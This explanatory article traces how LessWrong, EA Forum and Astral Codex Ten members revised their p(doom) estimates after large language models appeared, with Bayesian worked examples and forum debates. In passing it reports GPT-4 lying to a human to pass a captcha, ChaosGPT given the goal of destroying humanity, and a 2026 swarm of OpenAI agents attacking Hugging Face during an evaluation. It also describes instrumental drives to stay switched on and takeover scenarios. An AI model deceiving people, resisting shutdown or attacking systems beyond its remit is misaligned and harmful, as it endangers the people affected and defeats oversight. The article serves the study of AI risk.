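# How members of online forums changed their estimates of AI existential risk after large language models became prominent

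## The forums, the numbers and the events of 2022 and 2023

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained mainly to predict text. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known LLM, in November 2022, members of a few online forums had already spent more than a decade arguing about whether AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many had estimated the probability. Over the next four years, some raised their estimate, some lowered it and some kept it the same, and many explained why in public. Their posts and the forums' own surveys are a fairly detailed record of how people who had worried about AI early reacted after capable AI arrived, but the record is messy because people meant different things by their estimates and newcomers kept joining.

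### What people mean by p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use the term, in a May 2009 LessWrong comment making fun of the idea. Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that predicting the end got them attention and let them play the hero. He was writing about predictions of doom in general, not AI in particular, and cited Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in a book on humanity's prospects. Another user replied that, unlike in earlier ages, there were now plausible ways for the world to end.

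For years the expression was shorthand among LessWrong readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after GPT-4 came out and famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the danger. It caught on because reporters could easily compare people's views using a single percentage. That December Business Insider, citing a New York Times column, wrote that the term was "sweeping the tech world" and explained it as a score out of 100, on which something like 80 made a person a "doomer".

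The definition of p(doom) has stayed loose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Fifteen months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "doom" as a catch-all that also included people using AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wanted people working on the risk to drop the term. He listed several possible meanings: AI kills us within 5–10 years, AI kills us within 80–200 years, we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), or we die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. He thought there were about ten more, and that the probabilities of these meanings could differ wildly.

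In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, published estimates that differed widely depending on which outcome he was estimating. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) He gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover, meaning a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping us. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. That total consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover and 15 for other outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia.

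Any of the three figures could be taken as Christiano's p(doom). Headlines in early May used 50%. One reader, whose own figure for the broadest outcome was 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%, and was surprised that the two of them were so close. Christiano also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything in between. So a person's number can change without an update, meaning a change made in response to evidence.

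Differences in deadlines and conditions cause the same problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%, as Axios reported. Hubinger's period starts at the time of the estimate, whereas Christiano's starts when powerful AI arrives, so somebody who expects powerful AI in 2060 could agree with Christiano completely and still put the probability of extinction within Hubinger's decade close to zero. Bengio's figure of about 20%, from July 2023, combined several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. The better-than-even figure is the conditional risk, meaning the risk once such AI exists, and forum members often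 quote it without labelling it as conditional.

Hinton has two numbers for yet another reason. In 2024 he put his own independent impression above 50%, and his all-things-considered view at 10–20%.

### The forums and their readers

LessWrong is the oldest of the three forums most relevant here. According to the EA Forum's short history of the site, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main writers of the group blog Overcoming Bias from November 2006, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 with his own posts from that blog as its first content. Its stated subject was rationality, or how to reason better. LessWrong's lead moderator wrote in a 2023 guide for newcomers that Yudkowsky also hoped better reasoning would help people think about AI. The site's welcome page describes its team as mostly motivated by trying to make powerful AI turn out well.

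The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. By default, the forum keeps posts off its front page if they have no clear link to that purpose. Its members weigh AI risk against global health and animal welfare, so they can use estimates of the risk to decide about grants and careers.

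Astral Codex Ten is Scott Alexander's blog and has a very busy comment section. Alexander wrote for LessWrong in its first years and started Slate Star Codex, the predecessor to Astral Codex Ten, around 2013. His readers come for essays on psychiatry, politics and much else, and many of them have no special interest in AI.

The three audiences overlap heavily. Among the 558 people who filled in LessWrong's reader survey for 2023, 28% considered themselves members of effective altruism and another 35% "sorta" did. For Alexander's blog the shares were 34% and 34%. Half the respondents lived in the United States, the median age was 29, and more than half worked or studied in some branch of computing, about 16% of them in AI. More than two in five had never posted or commented on LessWrong. People who write long posts about their p(doom) are therefore a small share of those who answer the surveys,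 and their views may differ from those of other respondents.

Members of forums such as LessWrong tend to state their beliefs as probabilities, saying "15%" where others might say "fairly unlikely". The site's guide for newcomers says, "We are very Bayesian". Bayesian reasoning treats a belief as a degree of confidence, which is adjusted according to how much more likely an observation would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The moderator's example in the guide is that a member would give something a chance of 1% or lower instead of calling it extremely unlikely. Numbers make it easier to see when two people disagree and when one of them changes their mind. Members applaud each other for saying "oops", and they also like to bet. It is less clear whether a stated 15% should be treated as a measurement, and some forum members who give such figures say they find them of little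 use.

By the time that guide appeared, more and more people were finding LessWrong because of AI. The moderators, who check every first post and comment before it goes live, held newcomers who wanted to write about AI to a particularly high standard. In the comments on the guide, one user objected that a site with mostly AI posts could hardly call itself a site about rationality.

Reddit communities are looser than LessWrong. A large subreddit on AI includes casual visitors, and every vote counts the same. On LessWrong, users whose posts others have liked get stronger votes, and readers can vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it. Some subreddits are exceptions, and the lead moderator acknowledged that Change My View has some of the same aims as LessWrong. On forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, users attach a probability to a question with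 fixed wording and, usually, a date on which someone will settle it, and the site keeps score. Forum users can post without giving a probability or having their predictions scored.

### From goal-seeking agents to text predictors

Much of the early argument on LessWrong concerned a hypothetical AI agent, a system with a goal, a model of the world and the ability to choose the actions that would best achieve the goal. If such an agent were good at AI research, it could redesign itself, and each improved version would be better at redesigning itself again. If each gain made the next one easier to find, and if the changes were mostly to software and needed no new factories, the system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or even hours. Forum members called this "FOOM", a word meant to sound like an explosion. In this scenario there might be no time to correct mistakes,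 so the builders would have to give the system the right goal before the rapid improvement began.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a system of almost any ability could in principle pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. It rules out only the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine must also be kind, and does not predict which goals real systems will have.

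A second idea, instrumental convergence, explains why AI could be a threat. An agent can usually get more of whatever it wants by staying switched on and acquiring resources. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten could not see why an AI would have a drive to reproduce, since animals get theirs from genes that evolved to replicate. Another answered that an AI would not need that evolutionary history, because if it could pursue goals rationally, it would find copies of itself useful.

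Many people on the same forums doubted that take-off would be fast. *Other Existential Risks*, an early LessWrong post, argued that there was no reason to give a high probability to runaway superhuman intelligence on the short timescale Yudkowsky proposed, and that neither he nor anyone else at his institute had explained in detail why they expected it. A later critic on the EA Forum thought it would have been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident in a fast take-off, since its supporters had left many counter-arguments unaddressed. When other writers published the case for a slower take-off, some people were persuaded.

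LLMs were developed differently, by training on an enormous quantity of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. GPT-3 was roughly this kind of model. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI added a second stage in which people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, and further training made the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that people ranked highly.

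Large language models did not look much like the agent in the older arguments. Nobody had written a goal into them, and they had learned a great deal about what humans value because humans write about that constantly. They got better when companies spent months and a lot of money training the next version, and they showed no sign of improving themselves overnight. But nobody could tell from a model's internal numbers what it would do in a new situation, and companies soon began to turn the models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own. By September 2026 Axios was reporting great leaps in the autonomy of AI systems and in their ability to speed up AI research. The worst case on its list was AI improving AI faster than people could follow, which brought back the older FOOM scenario with language models at its center.

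### A short chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, which can do many tasks after seeing a few examples |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; an open letter asks AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful for at least six months |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
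| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |

For most of the public, the story begins with ChatGPT. It had a million users within five days and 100 million a month within two months, according to *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023). Google, Meta and Anthropic soon presented their own language models, and Microsoft built OpenAI's into its search engine, Bing. Forum members had known about GPT-3 for two years by then, and some had already despaired. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong as though humanity was expected to fail and the remaining question was how much dignity it could bring to the attempt. Measuring changes in estimates only from ChatGPT's release would therefore miss any conclusions that members had already drawn from GPT-3.

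According to Fortune (2023), one concern in the March 2023 letter was that existing models could be paving the way for superintelligent ones that threaten civilisation. Yudkowsky replied that a six-month halt would fix nothing and that the halt had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or militaries. In April, LessWrong members explained in a thread how their own estimates had changed. In May, people who ran the leading AI companies signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

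ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter and the statement all appeared within about six months. If one survey was taken in the summer of 2022 and another at the end of 2023, all four came between them. A difference in the surveys' results could therefore come from the new systems, from seeing prominent people become alarmed, or from new readers brought in by the publicity.

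## How evidence about language models should change a risk estimate

In early 2022, a LessWrong reader might have given AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, then tried ChatGPT that December. What the reader had expected to see determines whether the estimate should rise, fall or stay at 20%. Forum members try to work this out with Bayes' rule, which is easier to use with odds than with percentages.

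A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. Suppose the reader starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If ChatGPT was twice as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the odds become 2 to 4, or 33%. If it was half as likely, they become 1 to 8, or 11%. If it was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%, however impressive the chatbot is. Someone who thinks every route to AGI, good or bad, passes through fluent chatbots would use a ratio of 1.

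How much a new model should change a risk estimate also depends on how strongly the reader expected it. A reader who was already 95% sure that such a model would appear can't consistently raise a 20% estimate above about 21% when it does. The original 20% already included every scenario in which the model appears and a catastrophe follows, so those scenarios make up at most 20 of the 95 percentage points. ChatGPT was therefore weak evidence for LessWrong members who had used GPT-3 and expected more of the same, but it could be strong evidence for somebody who had thought conversational machines were decades away.

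### Timelines and conditional risk

It is hard to say directly how likely ChatGPT was "if a catastrophe is coming". People find it easier to estimate when AGI will arrive (their timelines) and how dangerous it would be if it arrived then (the conditional risk). The two combine like this:

p(doom) = the sum, over all arrival periods, of P(AGI arrives in that period) × P(catastrophe if AGI arrives in that period)

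The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI weaker than AGI. The table applies the formula to an imaginary person who makes two updates after seeing LLMs.

| | AGI by 2040 | AGI later this century | No AGI this century | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 30% × 40% = 12% | 50% × 15% = 7.5% | 20% × 0 = 0 | 19.5% |
| Timelines shorten | 60% × 40% = 24% | 30% × 15% = 4.5% | 10% × 0 = 0 | 28.5% |
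| Early conditional risk also falls | 60% × 25% = 15% | 30% × 15% = 4.5% | 10% × 0 = 0 | 19.5% |

Shorter timelines raise the person's p(doom) by nine points, from 19.5% to 28.5%. The person then decides that LLMs are easier to steer than the agents in the older arguments and cuts the risk from early AGI from 40% to 25%, which brings p(doom) back down to 19.5%. In a survey that recorded only p(doom) before and after these changes, LLMs would appear to have made no difference to this person.

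Both updates are large. Going from 30% to 60% on AGI by 2040 requires a likelihood ratio of 3.5, so the person must think LLMs are 3.5 times as likely to appear if AGI comes by 2040 as if it doesn't. Lowering the other estimate from 40% to 25% requires a ratio of one half, but the ratio for catastrophe as a whole is exactly 1.

It is also hard to say how much each update contributed, because the answer depends on which came first. If the person had cut the early risk first, p(doom) would have fallen by only 4.5 points, to 15%, because they still thought early AGI unlikely. Shorter timelines would then have added 4.5 points instead of 9. Two people who made the same updates in a different order could therefore honestly report different effects for each.

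In this example, p(doom) rises with shorter timelines mainly because early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. If the conditional risk were 25% in both periods, the same change in timelines would raise p(doom) only from 20% to 22.5%, entirely because AGI would be more likely to arrive this century.

### A poll on risk by arrival date

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, there was little research on whether AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) noted that people had put a lot of work into estimating when AGI would arrive and apparently much less into how the date affects the risk. On 14 September, the forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), asked forum members for their own estimates in *Forecasting thread*. The poll had five questions, each asking for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe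 if AGI arrived in a certain period. It ran jointly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and voters could see other people's names and forecasts along the scale.

The table gives the number of votes listed for each question and their median, next to Lifland's own answers.

| AGI arrives | Votes | Median risk | Range | elifland's risk | His chance of AGI arriving then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 87% | 3–99% | 65% | 1% |
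| 2025–2030 | 42 | 74.5% | 3–99% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2040 | 43 | 65% | 3–96% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 41 | 46% | 2–87% | 50% | 25% |
| After 2060 | 42 | 34% | 2–63% | 45% | 38% |

Most voters clearly believed that earlier arrival was more dangerous. The median estimate falls from each period to the next, and only two people gave a higher figure for the latest period they answered than for the earliest. The poll is much weaker evidence that they were right. The voters were about forty volunteers who could copy each other, and seeing all five questions together may have encouraged them to make their estimates fall steadily. One commenter asked which definition of AGI the poll was using. At least one person voted twice, not realising that the two forums shared a poll, and a second pair of votes also seems to come from one person, though removing the duplicates changes no median by more than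 three points. The individual votes are undated, so some people may have voted after ChatGPT came out.

The voters also disagreed far more about the level of risk than about how the date of AGI affects it. Their p(doom) forecasts for AGI arriving in the 2030s ranged from 3% to 96%. Someone at the bottom of that range could shorten their timelines by any amount without reaching a high p(doom).

Lifland thought timelines mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". Weighting his risk estimate for each arrival period by the probability he gave that period yields an overall risk of 50.45%. If he became certain that AGI would arrive before 2025, his estimate would rise only to 65%. He explained this by dividing the good outcomes, about half of all cases, into three groups. In 10% of all cases, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers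 solve alignment through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AI systems. More years would help them, although a later arrival might also mean less time with strong systems to study. In the last 20%, governments and companies slow development down. He wasn't sure whether a later date would make this easier, since people with no interest in alignment might by then be leading development.

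A commenter on the LessWrong version raised a problem with using the formula. This person had short timelines and had often said that things would probably be fine if AGI was as far off as more patient forecasters thought. Yet their risk estimates for late AGI came out higher than they had expected. They realised that if AGI arrived in 2042, the patient forecasters might have been right, but something strange might also have happened, and they thought the strange worlds were more dangerous. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 might have led to a ban that lasted until North Korea built AGI.

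A person who shortens their timelines may also have to change their conditional risks, because the cases in which AGI still arrives late are a different mix than before. If this raised the late risk in the worked example from 15% to 25%, the total after the change in timelines would be 31.5% instead of 28.5%.

### Predicting a future estimate

Bayes' rule also requires a person's current estimate to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This is called conservation of expected evidence. Someone at 10% who expects their later estimates to average 15% should move to 15% now.

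A person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, has a p(doom) of 10%. When they find out whether AGI is coming, their estimate will move to either 20% or 0%. They know in advance that it will change, but because the two outcomes are equally likely, their average future estimate is still 10%.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), written soon after the release of GPT-4, Joe Carlsmith worried that people were breaking this rule. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had noticed that whenever a company released a better model, many people who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried. That made sense if the model was better than they had expected. But if they could already foresee that GPT-5 would be impressive, they shouldn't wait for its release to become worried.

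Carlsmith used an election to show that a rational person can predict the direction of their next update, although some people think this principle rules that out. If you are 99% sure who won before you open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that reading it will raise your confidence. The 99% chance of a one-point rise balances the 1% chance of a 99-point fall.

He then supposed that a person is 80% sure GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and that their p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. But they might just say 10%, because GPT-6 is far away and nothing feels frightening. Or they might do the calculation but underestimate how worried a scary GPT-6 would make them, using 20% instead of 50%, and get 18%. Then GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, as they expected, and they jump to 50%.

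Such a person could also make a bad bet. Suppose they agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 at that point, so it looks like a good deal. By the time they have to sell, they think it is worth $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting.)

Carlsmith thought he had made this kind of mistake himself. His 2021 report multiplied the probabilities of several steps to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. He had put the chance of the relevant kind of AI existing by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if it did. On reflection, he didn't expect to feel 92% safe when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, he raised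 his estimate to over 10% a year later. He thought new evidence might justify some of the change, but he was inclined to think the 5% had simply been wrong.

### Why worry can rise before it falls

Evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried. Carlsmith saw it as a warning sign if they kept getting more worried. But there are exceptions, including one he borrowed from the researcher Katja Grace.

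You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will reach the one-mile point, see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. So you will probably become more worried, even though you will probably survive, and your worry will end if the waterfall turns out to be small.

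Someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, starts with a risk estimate of 10%. There is a 50% chance that AGI never comes and their estimate drops to 0. There is a 40% chance that AGI arrives and proves safe, in which case their estimate doubles to 20% and then drops to 0. The remaining 10% is the chance of catastrophe. When their estimate doubles, they may have learned only that AGI is coming, and nothing new about how dangerous it is.

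This works only if the person can't judge the danger until late. If you could hear from a mile away how big the waterfall was, you might calm down before you reached it. Carlsmith expected at least some clues about AI to arrive early and thought people should look hard for them, though he accepted that things might look fine until shortly before they went badly wrong. He criticized people who used this possibility selectively. In 2018 he overheard someone say they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", and he replied in the essay that evidence doesn't work like that.

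There is also a limit on how much a person can expect their estimate to grow: the chance that it will ever grow x-fold can be at most 1 in x. Someone at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. One of Carlsmith's readers on the EA Forum proved this by contradiction. If the chance of reaching x times the current estimate were higher than 1 in x, the average of the later estimates would be above the current one, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case. The waterfall example and the example of a 50% chance of AGI both reach the limit exactly, because the alternative in each is zero.

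The limit is very strict for people with tiny estimates. Carlsmith used a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later called even that "too generous". Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%. If they also think GPT-6 is more likely than not to be very impressive, seeing an impressive GPT-6 can't double their estimate. They would need more surprising evidence to reach 1%.

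At the other extreme, the limit applies to the chance of survival. A person who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, since that drop would make survival a hundred times more likely. Ordinary falls in p(doom) have no such limit. The same EA Forum reader gave the example of someone whose estimate is 10%, with a 60% chance of falling to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The estimate will probably halve, but its expected value is still 10%.

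Carlsmith didn't want people to defend an old estimate for the sake of consistency. He thought someone who had said 0.1% last year and was at 10% now, or who reached 90% on seeing GPT-6, should "just say 'oops'". The 90% case was hypothetical. By his own limit, a person at 10% should have given at most a 1 in 9 chance of ever reaching 90%, so if they do reach it, either something unlikely has happened or the 10% was a mistake.

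Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. This comparison doesn't show whether his own estimate had changed since 2023.

### Objections and a worked case

One reader on the EA Forum concluded from Carlsmith's essay that Bayesian reasoning wasn't for them. They didn't believe anybody has well-defined probabilities for everything they might believe in future, and thought people should just look at the reasons they have now. Carlsmith partly agreed. He imagined someone badgered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. Formally, this is an almost impossible update, but the person has only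 made up two numbers. Still, people can notice that they expect GPT-6 to be frightening and haven't allowed for it in today's estimate, even without a complete set of probabilities.

On LessWrong, a reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* disputed the claim that evidence tends to move people towards the truth, arguing that when you predict where a random walk will end up, half of the steps may take you further from the answer. Another reader argued that a long run of updates in the same direction can be rational when people are learning about something that changes slowly. Economists had found that markets' forecasts of interest rates seemed to follow this pattern. So a forum member whose p(doom) rose after every major model release between 2022 and 2026 did not necessarily reason badly. They did if they expected their estimate to rise on average and had not already raised it to account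 for that.

Regular swings are harder to justify. A third LessWrong reader calculated that someone whose estimate is 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of it rising to 30% and falling back ten times. Paul Christiano warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Repeating that swing a few times would fail the same test, since even one rise and return should have a chance of about 25% at most. Carlsmith admitted to similar swings and passed on Grace's suggestion that people can only keep part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, survey answers will partly reflect which arguments each person was thinking about that day.

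People can also change their estimate because they notice a flaw in their reasoning, without seeing any new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 EA Forum post, is an unusually clear example. Its author had reported 3.38% about a year earlier. They had started from an "inside view" of 37.5%, based on their own assessment of the arguments, then cut it by more than a factor of ten to account for outside considerations such as the low estimates of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). By 2026 the author's inside view had risen to 42.22%, and they had decided that their old way of discounting it was wrong. They instead took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on the inside view, and got 17.42%.

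If the author had kept the old discount and changed only the inside view, p(doom) would have risen from 3.38% to about 4.1%. If the author had switched to the new method first, it would have risen to 15.5%, and the new inside view would have added the last 1.9 points. Either way, at most two of the 14 points come from the author's reassessment of the arguments over that year. The rest come from changing how the author combined the inside view with other people's opinions.

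## What forum members said changed their minds

On 22 April 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a LessWrong member started a thread called *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up* to ask how others had changed their estimates. The member had heard many people raise their p(doom) because AGI seemed closer, but hardly anyone ask whether LLMs were less dangerous than the AI that LessWrong used to imagine. This made them feel "very much as if I'm in a cult".

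The questioner doubted that a disorganized species could have stumbled into a safer kind of AI than LLMs. They thought a language model would find it much harder to reach superintelligence at all, and much harder to FOOM, or improve itself rapidly to that level. They expected making LLMs creative and reliable to be harder than keeping them from being too creative. They also thought that LLMs fell back on ordinary human wisdom on many topics, and that even AutoGPT, a then-new program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to work through its own task list, couldn't really think in private.

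### Up, down and unchanged

A member called DirectedEvolution, who said they were not an expert, gave the fullest case for a higher estimate. They had thought that giving AI agency, the ability to make and adapt plans for any goal, would take elaborate engineering, but AutoGPT appeared almost immediately. They had also expected that only huge central computers could run a trained model, but it now looked as if many companies would sell roughly comparable models and anyone could get an open or hacked one. Someone had also told ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT, to destroy humanity, which DirectedEvolution took as overwhelming evidence for the orthogonality thesis.

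ChaosGPT is weaker evidence. It showed that a program built on an LLM would accept a terrible goal from its user. The argument for doom also depends on AI ending up with bad goals when its makers are trying to give it good ones. ChaosGPT doesn't support that step, because its user chose its goal.

The questioner replied that DirectedEvolution seemed to be describing a programmer who uses AI to create a disease. OpenAI already tested for such harms, and the questioner expected companies to restrict access to their best models until experts had learned what the models could do. This restriction helps only if the company controls access to the model. In an EA Forum thread about what people had learned in 2023, one member had become more worried about open models because they were quickly catching up with GPT-4 and Facebook had decided to champion them.

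Another LessWrong member had expected AGI around 2045, when cheap computers would match the estimated computing power of the human brain. They now saw a significant chance of a take-off within the decade, and a small chance that it had started the day before but had not reached them yet. They mentioned the short gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4, the models' ability to write code, and a test in which GPT-4 got past a captcha by lying to a human. They reported only their timelines, not whether their p(doom) had changed.

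The forum member mako yass said their timelines had shortened but their p(doom) had fallen, because machines now seemed more likely to work out what people mean by "good" before they had enough agency to seriously deceive anyone or escape the lab. In the older scenario, an agent might become powerful before anyone knew how to tell it what to want. Even so, many of mako yass's old interests no longer made sense to them with so little time left, and they were considering retraining.

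Another member agreed that LLMs didn't seem inherently dangerous and was confused by the alarm. They distinguished how many kinds of task a system can attempt from how far it can get with any one of them. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, got very far with one task but couldn't do others, while LLMs could attempt almost anything but not get very far. This member still worried that companies would put LLMs into every kind of product, collect data from each and build extra software around the models until these limitations disappeared.

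Raemon, one of the site's moderators, had hardly changed their views in the past year. GPT-2, released in 2019, had already convinced them that language models could do several kinds of thinking, using building blocks similar to those of Raemon's own mind. GPT-4 mostly confirmed this, though Raemon would have changed their mind if it had turned out not to be useful. This is consistent with the rule that evidence someone already expects can't change their beliefs much. Raemon also thought the questioner had misunderstood members, who were citing LLMs as proof that a certain kind of progress was possible, not claiming that LLMs themselves were dangerous.

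Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, rejected the premise. He thought events were well within the range that people had predicted, with a few surprises, and he didn't count difficulty with FOOM among them. He agreed that training a system to predict the world first and develop agency later was safer than training it on ever more video games until it could play "Real Life". But he still thought things would probably not be fine. He thought building a collection of separate AI services would have been much safer than building one general system.

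One critic took Kokotajlo to mean Yudkowsky's predictions, in which an AI rewrites its own source code, becomes completely alien, invents powerful nanotechnology and takes over the world. The critic thought these were mostly wrong because human brains are already energy-efficient and biology leaves little room for better nanotechnology. The critic also argued that AI companies were training systems on human thoughts, which would produce human-like minds rather than alien ones. Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't meant only Yudkowsky's views, that a fast takeover doesn't need nanotechnology, and that AI could still become much more intelligent than humans.

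This argument is hard to settle from memory. Another member pointed out that "hypothesized AI" was only the last step, and that the path to it could be very weird. They thought that before GPT, many people would have named a different method as the most likely route to AGI but left a lot of probability for others. LLMs didn't contradict expectations that broad, but people who held them can't claim to have predicted LLMs. Kokotajlo had at least published a scenario with dates, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and said in 2023 that AI capabilities were almost exactly on its trend.

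### People who build agents on purpose

Forum members used to work hard to explain how a system trained only to predict text might become an agent by accident. After ChatGPT, some decided the explanation was unnecessary. In *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a LessWrong member wrote that their own explanation had involved "fancy causal stories" about a model learning better and better ways to search for solutions. They now expected people to try their hardest to turn LLMs into agents as soon as possible, because agents that can carry out long tasks are much more useful.

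The same member expected companies and hobbyists to connect many copies of a model into something like a research community. Each new model would make all of these communities more capable at once, and somebody would eventually tell one to improve itself. Human instructions might then be as likely to destroy the world as any goal the AI developed on its own. A commenter asked why this was a surprise, since it had seemed the most obvious thing for people to try. The member admitted they had never asked themselves the question directly.

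An EA Forum member who had lowered their estimate in 2023 argued roughly that if people have to turn a model into an agent, they can also decide not to. The member thought that LLMs weren't very agentic by default, although people could make them behave like agents, and that GPT-4 was bad at this mainly because it wasn't capable enough yet. So the member worried less about what might happen while a company trained the next GPT and more about what people would do with it afterwards. They were more worried about deliberate misuse than misalignment over the next five years.

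The LessWrong member who expected research communities of LLMs also thought they would have an advantage, because people could inspect every message and automate the search for bad intentions, and because many agents would find it harder to deceive anyone if they had to coordinate. An incident in July 2026 tested this hope. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents coordinated a successful attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer reported that two researchers from METR, a group that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days investigating the attack. So outsiders could study the agents' behaviour in detail afterwards, but nobody had stopped the attack in time.

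### The dispute over human values

The argument that LLMs learn what people value before they become powerful made mako yass less worried. It also started a much longer dispute about whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, should have become more optimistic because of GPT-4.

The dispute involves three questions: whether an AI understands what people value, whether its builders can get a usable description of those values out of it, and whether it will act on them. Many critics thought MIRI had expected AI to fail to understand human values. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, called that a misreading, because he thought MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But he argued that MIRI had also expected a usable description of those values to be hard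 to get, and that GPT-4 had made getting one look much easier.

For evidence, Barnett went back to MIRI's old papers and talks. In 2016, MIRI researcher Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he thought was a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what a person means and gives sensible answers to moral questions. He argued that a future model could therefore judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person could, and that its builders could use those judgments as a goal. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers.

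Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the really difficult part had always been getting something into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. Human values are complicated, he argued, so a lot has to go exactly right to put them into those preferences. He thought progress on prediction helped about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4, and so hadn't phrased its older explanations with such a system in mind.

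Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he had not made, since the post had explicitly said that MIRI expected AI to understand people. Another member tried to clarify the discussion by summarizing both positions, and Barnett accepted the summary of his own. According to the summary, Yudkowsky thought human values were a small target that nobody would hit by chance, while Barnett thought builders could now specify that target very briefly by asking GPT what is good.

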